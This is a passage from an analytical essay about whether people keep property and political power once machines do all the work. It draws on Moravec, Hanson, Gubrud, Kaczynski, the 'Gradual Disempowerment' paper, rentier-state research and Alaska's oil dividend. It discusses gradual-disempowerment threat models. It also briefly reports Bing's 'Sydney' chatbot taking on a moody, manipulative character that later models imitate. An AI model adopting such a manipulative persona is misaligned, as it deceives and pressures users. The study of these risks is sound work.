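Even if Hanson is right that the machines within each country would respect its courts, people could still lose everything in a war between countries. On October 1, 1998, when Hanson announced his growth model on the Extropians list, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, replied that "the flip side of rapid progress is incredibly destructive wars". He thought the steady boom in the model was improbable. If it did happen, he expected it to shatter national economies and probably end in the violent death of a significant fraction of mankind.

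The weaker of his two reasons was that, judging by the Middle Ages, people who don't work for a living generally take up wars of conquest. But medieval lords were trained warriors whose wealth came from controlling land by force. Alaskans receive a state dividend without having to work for it, and this has not led them to wars of conquest.

His better reason came from the paper he recommended, *Nanotechnology and International Security* by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud was mainly concerned with molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build things, including copies of themselves, from individual molecules. But he thought advanced AI would have the same effect if it fully automated weapons production. Nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate because neither side could expect to survive a war. Automated factories could upset that stalemate because they could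 build an arsenal cheaply and double it repeatedly in a short time.

If two equal countries double their arsenals every ten years, a three-month head start gives one a lead of less than 2 percent. If arsenals double every month, the same head start makes it eight times as strong. This is dangerous even if neither country wants a war, because each knows that the other could pull ahead before diplomats could arrange a meeting. Once both have built up, their forces meet at sea and in space, where Gubrud thought whoever struck first would have an advantage. New weapons might also make nuclear arsenals vulnerable, so neither side could be confident that it could strike back.

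Gubrud added an economic reason. If each country can make whatever it needs from local materials, trade declines and countries lose "a powerful source of common interest in a stable world order". This would happen just as the new machines opened up minerals in the oceans, Antarctica and space that countries could quarrel over. Hanson had argued that short people spare tall people partly because they live and work with them. By the same logic, countries that stopped trading would have less reason to spare each other.

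The paper makes a strong case that rapid growth would be dangerous, but it doesn't show that war is likely, let alone as likely as Yudkowsky thought. Its conclusion depends on production speeding up greatly and on attack being easier than defense. Hanson had written in 1994 that uploads would make soldiers cheaper, but that little could be inferred from this about the relative cost of offense and defense. Gubrud himself thought countries could avoid the worst with arms control, inspections and eventually a shared security system, although this would require unprecedented cooperation.

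### When would it pay to take the land?

Suppose the village produces $200,000 a day, with 5 percent going to people from their property and the rest to the machines. If the machines take everything the people own, they gain $10,000 a day, but they also show one another that property isn't safe. If each machine then spends 10 percent of its previous income on guards, the guards cost $19,000 a day in total, and the machines would have been better off leaving the people alone. If each spends only 2 percent, the guards cost $3,800 and the machines still gain $6,200 a day from the robbery.

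Human property is therefore safe only if machines both need courts and can't rob people without making one another fear for their own property. The German example shows that a state can sometimes rob one group without alarming the rest. Human owners would be safer if their claims were hard to separate from everyone else's, for example if people and machines held shares in the same companies and a court couldn't cancel one set without casting doubt on the other. Robbery must also leave the machines worse off, and the loss of trade with people becomes a weaker deterrent over time. If people eventually have nothing to sell that machines can't make for themselves, the machines lose no trade by robbing them.

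Many machines of similar strength can restrain one another, which is why Moravec wanted antitrust clauses. A single dominant machine would not need courts. But Gubrud's argument starts from rivals that are roughly equal, and equality keeps the peace only if a defender can survive a first strike.

In 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, one of Moravec's models for a life of leisure. Kuwaitis could not have driven the Iraqi army out by themselves. A coalition led by the United States did so the following year, partly because its members wanted a secure supply of oil and didn't want countries to redraw borders by force. People living among more powerful machines would likewise need some of those machines to have their own reasons to defend human property.

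Scholars at the 2025 Cambridge workshop on law-following AI suggested letting machines own property. A machine with savings would lose a great deal if property stopped being safe. But it would also be the kind of thrifty owner that gradually outbids people for land. Property rights for machines could therefore make robbery less likely and still leave people unable to afford land, unless people taxed the machines and could still enforce those taxes.

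## Would voters keep power over a state that no longer needs their work?

Moravec's protections all depend on elections. Voters set the tax that pays the pensions, correct the laws built into robot companies and decide whether an emigrant may leave a copy on Earth. Moravec saw no precedent or motive for giving robots the vote. He expected people's main task as voters to be protecting their retirement benefits by making sure the robot industries kept supporting them. He admitted that the robots would be "a moving target", but he thought the means of controlling them would improve too.

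Voters have power only if officials count their ballots, losing politicians leave office, and police and soldiers obey the winners. Moravec explained at length why robot companies would obey the law, but not why a government would keep obeying voters it no longer needed as workers, taxpayers or soldiers.

### Pensioners, strikers and majorities

Retired people are the best evidence for Moravec's view. They no longer work or serve in the army, and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Americans call Social Security the "third rail" of politics because trying to cut it can end a politician's career.

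But today's pensioners live among workers whom the state needs. Those workers have retired parents and expect to retire themselves, so a government that stopped paying pensions would also anger its taxpayers, soldiers and police. People in Moravec's society would lack this protection because everyone there is a pensioner.

Suppose 40 workers in the village produce $1,000 a day, and the council takes $200 of it in tax. If the council cancels the next election, the workers can strike, and the council will lose $200 a day. Once robots produce everything, the villagers can no longer threaten the council's income by refusing to work.

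Elections also protect majorities better than minorities. If taxes on the robots bring in $1,000 a day for 100 villagers, each gets $10. A majority of 51 could vote to stop paying the other 49 and get $19.61 each. A village that expelled half its people today would lose the income from their work, but a village supported by robots would lose no income. The 49 would need a constitution that the majority couldn't easily change, and somebody willing to enforce it.

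### The Unabomber's two futures

A much darker forecast appeared in September 1995, when The Washington Post printed *Industrial Society and Its Future*, the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski. Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor whom the press knew only as the Unabomber, had killed three people and wounded many others with homemade bombs over seventeen years. He had promised to stop killing if a major newspaper published the manifesto. The FBI arrested him the following April.

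The manifesto describes two futures in which machines do everything better than people. In one, people let the machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, though nobody hands the machines power and they don't seize it. Eventually, running society becomes too complex for human minds, and people depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

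In Kaczynski's other future, a small elite controls the large systems and no longer needs anyone's work, so the masses are "superfluous, a useless burden on the system". A ruthless elite might kill them, and a milder one might use propaganda to lower the birth rate until they died out. A kind elite would meet everyone's physical needs, find everyone a hobby and treat anyone who was dissatisfied. Kaczynski thought people might then be happy, but only in the way that domestic animals are.

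Life under Kaczynski's benevolent elite would materially resemble life on Moravec's pension, but Moravec's pensioners can vote out whoever sets the pension. In his passage, Kaczynski doesn't mention elections or explain how the elite would get around them.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil reprinted the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Bill Joy read an advance copy and was troubled by the passage before he turned the page and learned that Kaczynski had written it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. He called the bombings murderous and "criminally insane", but saw some merit in this passage's reasoning. He began showing it to friends and watching them react when they learned who wrote it. Then he read Moravec's *Robot* and found it "surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's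 argument".

Joy also consulted Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, who told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis was talking about humans merging with robots. This is no comfort as an answer to Kaczynski, because people slide into the first of Kaczynski's futures by getting used to each step.

Joy ended by urging researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. Kurzweil replied that only a totalitarian state could enforce such a broad ban, and that the ban would drive the work underground. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid (2000) objected that Joy had left society out of his forecast. They cited public opposition to genetically modified food, which had recently forced companies to retreat. Their objection is fair against Kaczynski too, but the shoppers who refused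 the food had power because the companies needed their money.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Thirty years after the manifesto, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, described in detail how people might drift into such dependence. They argue that people keep institutions on their side through deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also argue that institutions need human work and thought, so they can't stray very far from what people will put up with. The authors think this need matters more than the deliberate acts, and that people underrate it because no society has ever been without it.

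People matter to the economy as both buyers and workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, and about 60 percent of output pays for labor. A town has coffee shops because its residents want coffee and earn the money to buy it. If machines do the work and control more of the spending, businesses will increasingly serve machines. People might still get richer every year while having less and less influence over what the economy does, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities.

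The loss can begin before the machines are ready. A student who expects AI to read X-rays in ten years has little reason to train as a radiologist, and a hospital has little reason to train her. David Duvenaud, one of the co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that investors will ask why they should invest in human skills that will earn less than full automation. Expecting people to fall behind therefore discourages investment in their skills, which makes them more likely to fall behind.

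Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a contest in which ideas and customs survive by spreading. Until now, ideas and customs have needed people to sustain them, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. This roughly limited how harmful a belief could become. AI systems that write, recommend and read could sustain beliefs without that limit.

They give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and later models were trained on those texts. Models from other companies will now act like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm, but the character spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

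Culture matters for Moravec's plan because it shapes what people vote for. If AI companions, news summaries and advisers form people's opinions, voters may keep all their formal rights but vote in ways that serve someone else's purposes. Moravec expected companies to steer their customers in a similar way.

Governments depend on citizens for taxes, for staff and for the use of force. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that some of them have relatives in it. Automated police and soldiers would have no relatives, and better surveillance could let a government break up protests before they start. If AI systems also draft and interpret the laws, citizens may need another AI system to find out what their rights are, and all of this could happen while elections continue.

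### Why one institution might not rescue the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to protect people from the economy, as Moravec hoped to do, only moves the problem. The council depends on the 40 villagers while they pay it $200 a day, but once it pays them $1,000 a day from taxes on the robots, they depend on it. The pension solves the economic problem by making people rely completely on the government to behave well, just as the government loses its practical reasons to do so.

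The same connections that let one institution correct another can also spread the damage. A company that replaces its staff with AI has more profit to spend on lobbying and media. If it uses the money to win looser rules and public support, it can automate more and earn more, even if no AI system seeks power. Tobacco companies spent profits on influencing both politicians and public opinion for decades, though they had to hire people to do it.

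*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that institutions may come to treat human deliberation as an expense. If a village council takes two weeks to discuss a permit that a program could grant in a minute, a company that would earn $2,000 a day with the permit loses $28,000 by waiting. The council can spare the company that loss by leaving the decision to the program. Each choice like this may be sensible, but after enough of them the council has nothing left to decide.

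Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenues, and building AI delegates to represent people's interests. They also want to track warning signs, such as the share of large company decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of new laws. But they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Rules that keep humans in charge usually cost money, and the more they cost, the harder companies and countries will try to avoid them.

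### Income that comes out of the ground

Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse* by comparing AI to oil. Some states already get most of their income from sources other than their people's work. Political scientists call them *rentier states*, and many have served their citizens badly.

Drago and Laine start from what a government gets back when it spends money on people. Suppose a year of schooling costs $3,000 and raises a worker's pay by $1,000 a year. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government collects an extra $12,000 over a forty-year career, so even a selfish ruler would pay for the schooling. If machines do the work, it brings in no extra tax. Drago and Laine argue that governments will then have lost a reason to fund schools, even if, as some people reply, parents will always want human teachers.

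They propose measuring how far the process has gone by the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies. In 2022, taxes on all companies provided 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75 percent. If rich countries' share from AI companies approaches these oil figures, the curse is taking hold. By this test, Moravec's pension, which relies on taxing robot companies, would make every country more dependent on those companies than Saudi Arabia now is on oil.

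They expect AI to be worse than oil in two ways. Oil runs out, so even a careless ruler has some reason to develop other industries, but AI keeps improving. An oil state also still needs people as officials, guards and soldiers, while AI and robots could eventually fill those jobs too.

Who can fight has affected how widely political power is shared, and robot soldiers could concentrate it again. Drago and Laine cite research on the ancient world, where bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers, who dominated everyone else, could carry weapons made from it. Iron was common enough to arm many ordinary men, and power spread more widely.

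*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) disputes this for dictatorships, arguing that AI will make them less secure in the long run. A dictator controls people through fear and appeals to loyalty, honor and sacrifice, but an AI agent can't be punished and has no sense of honor. Hackers might also turn the system against him. This may be true, but it is of limited help to voters, because a hacker who takes over the robot police doesn't need voters' work either.

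### What oil did to democracies

The evidence that oil harms democracy is weaker than the comparison suggests. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for differences such as income. He suggested that governments with oil money can tax lightly, which gives people less reason to demand a say in government, and can buy off opponents or pay for a stronger security force.

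Comparisons between countries can mislead, however. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy with oil, but it was a monarchy before anyone found the oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared countries with their own past, using data from as far back as 1800. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and if anything became more democratic.

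Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that the long period hides a change in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the industry, and from about that time oil made a move to democracy less likely in the same data. If Andersen and Ross are right, the harm depends on the money reaching the government, and Moravec wanted the robots' money to go to the government too.

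Most of this research is about whether dictatorships become democratic. The voters in Moravec's scenario already live in democracies, and the evidence is more encouraging for them. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with strong democracies beforehand did not.

Norway is the standard example of a democracy that has managed a windfall. It had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Norwegian governments aim to spend only about 3 percent of the fund a year, or roughly $9,000 per person, which isn't enough to live on in Norway. The government still gets most of its revenue from elsewhere, much of it from taxes on workers, so Norway doesn't show that a democracy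 can do without its workers.

Dictatorships with similar oil wealth have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared two countries that were desperately poor in the 1970s and then each had a single autocrat for decades.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource income per person, 1995–2014 | Just over $8,000 | Just over $8,000 |
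| Deaths of young children per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Deaths of young children per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |

These figures contradict the claim in *Position* (2026), a proposal for taxing AI tokens, that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oil money doesn't force a ruler to neglect his people. But Eibl and Hertog find that autocrats share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt, and Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion. Drago and Laine object that a ruler with AI surveillance and armed drones would have much less to fear from revolt, and that a ruler who gives in to a threat can return to repression once it has passed.

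Kuwait, which Moravec took as a model, had an elected parliament with a long record of pressing the government for benefits. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Within months the government began taking citizenship from tens of thousands of people, and with it their right to a share of the oil wealth.

### How Alaskans defended their dividend

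Alaska comes closest to testing Moravec's claim about what voters would do. The state abolished its income tax in 1980 and has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982, so for more than forty years Alaskans have voted on money the state gives them rather than takes from them.

Alaska's voters have guarded their oil fund dividend closely. When the state asked in 1999 whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, more than 80 percent of voters said no. But in 2016, after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, cutting each resident's payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state supreme court upheld the cut the next year, ruling that the legislature has to approve the dividend annually like any other spending. In 2018 voters elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full amount. Legislators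 have still usually paid less than the old formula would give, because schools and other services need the money too.

The constitution protects the fund, and nobody has emptied it. But only an ordinary law set the size of the dividend, and politicians cut the dividend as soon as money was short. This suggests Moravec's voters should write the pension into a constitution, preferably as a share of output, while governments still need them. *Position* likewise argues for passing AI taxes before governments lose the incentive.

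We can't infer from Alaska how long a constitution would last under Moravec's conditions, because most Alaskan adults have jobs, and the federal government, which protects their right to vote, depends on taxes that working people pay.

### Would people let it happen?

Some critics think Kulveit and colleagues are wrong to assume that handing decisions to AI is bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so AI systems that reliably wanted what people want might govern much better, in which case refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. It also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they appear. Other skeptics expect people with honest AI advisers to ask them where things are heading and change course if they don't like the answer.

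Kulveit and colleagues' main reply is that society could drift away from what people want even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. For example, two villages might each have a company that pays $1,000 a day in tax. If one village replaces its slow council with a program, both companies move there, and it collects $2,000 a day while the other collects nothing. An honest adviser would therefore tell each village to automate. Once both have done so, each collects $1,000 a day again but no longer governs itself.

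But the advisers could also tell the villages to sign a treaty keeping both councils, then help write it and check that both sides kept to it. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI will make such agreements easier more quickly than it makes them necessary. Two villages could probably manage it, but it would be much harder for two hundred countries, some of them hostile to one another.

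Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that in these scenarios technology pushes society toward disaster and people hardly resist. Every feedback loop in them makes things worse, although real societies have strikes, political movements and governments that reverse themselves. People also react to what they expect. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and in the same way the expectation of AI that replaces everyone could set off an upheaval before the AI exists. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a *social singularity*.

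This is the most useful of the criticisms, because it identifies the time when voters are strongest. Workers who expect to lose their jobs in five years can still strike this year. Jedlička exaggerates when he says that Kulveit and colleagues describe a slide without meaningful opposition. They do discuss resistance, but they say much more about why it might fail than about how it might succeed. Jedlička doesn't claim that the upheaval would go well, and a frightened society might hand power to whoever promised order.

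*Rules Before Oracles* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of how people would spend their time. It argues that Athenian democracy worked as well as it did because citizens had time for it, and that modern voters elect representatives partly because they have jobs. If AI does the work, people could govern themselves directly again. This might appeal to Moravec's tribes, and it would give pensioners something meaningful to do.

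Athens is an awkward example, though, because slaves did much of its work and had no vote. Its poorer citizens also had a source of power besides free time, since they rowed the warships the city depended on. An Athenian critic of democracy, known to historians as the Old Oligarch, grudgingly accepted that the poor should have a large say for this reason. Free time would let people use power they already had without making a government need them.

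Drago and Laine want to keep people useful for as long as possible. They want companies to build AI that complements workers, and ordinary people to own and run AI systems before full automation arrives. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. They admit that human work can't stay competitive forever, but a few extra years would give voters more time to secure their position. Moravec thought the vote would be enough, so he never considered slowing automation to give voters more time.

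### Did the later writers know Moravec and Hanson?

Kulveit and colleagues cite three works by Hanson, none from the 1990s. Two are recent essays on cultural drift. They cite the third, *The Age of Em*, for the point that AI workers, unlike human experts, can be copied, and as an earlier picture of an economy too fast for ordinary people. *The Age of Em* grew out of the 1994 essay on uploads, so that essay clearly influenced this part of their argument through the book.

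Kulveit and colleagues don't cite Moravec, Joy or Kaczynski. Their account of machines bidding up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities is very close to Moravec's, and their account of drift is very close to Kaczynski's. They may have read these writers without citing them, or picked up the ideas indirectly, perhaps through Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which they cite and which draws on both Moravec and Hanson. But the similarity to Moravec isn't enough to show that he influenced them.

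Drago and Laine mention Moravec only in the phrase "Moravec's paradox", the observation that reasoning is easier for machines than seeing and moving. They use it to suggest that robots may lag behind other AI. They don't mention Hanson, or the pension or the voters in Moravec's scenario. But their account of AI replacing a company's staff from the bottom up, ending with the chief executive, is much like the one Platt gave in Wired in 1995.

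Kulveit and colleagues take the idea of the rentier state from *The Rentier State*, a 1987 book edited by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani. The book came out six years before Moravec presented Kuwait as a model, so he could have known the main objection to relying on the vote.
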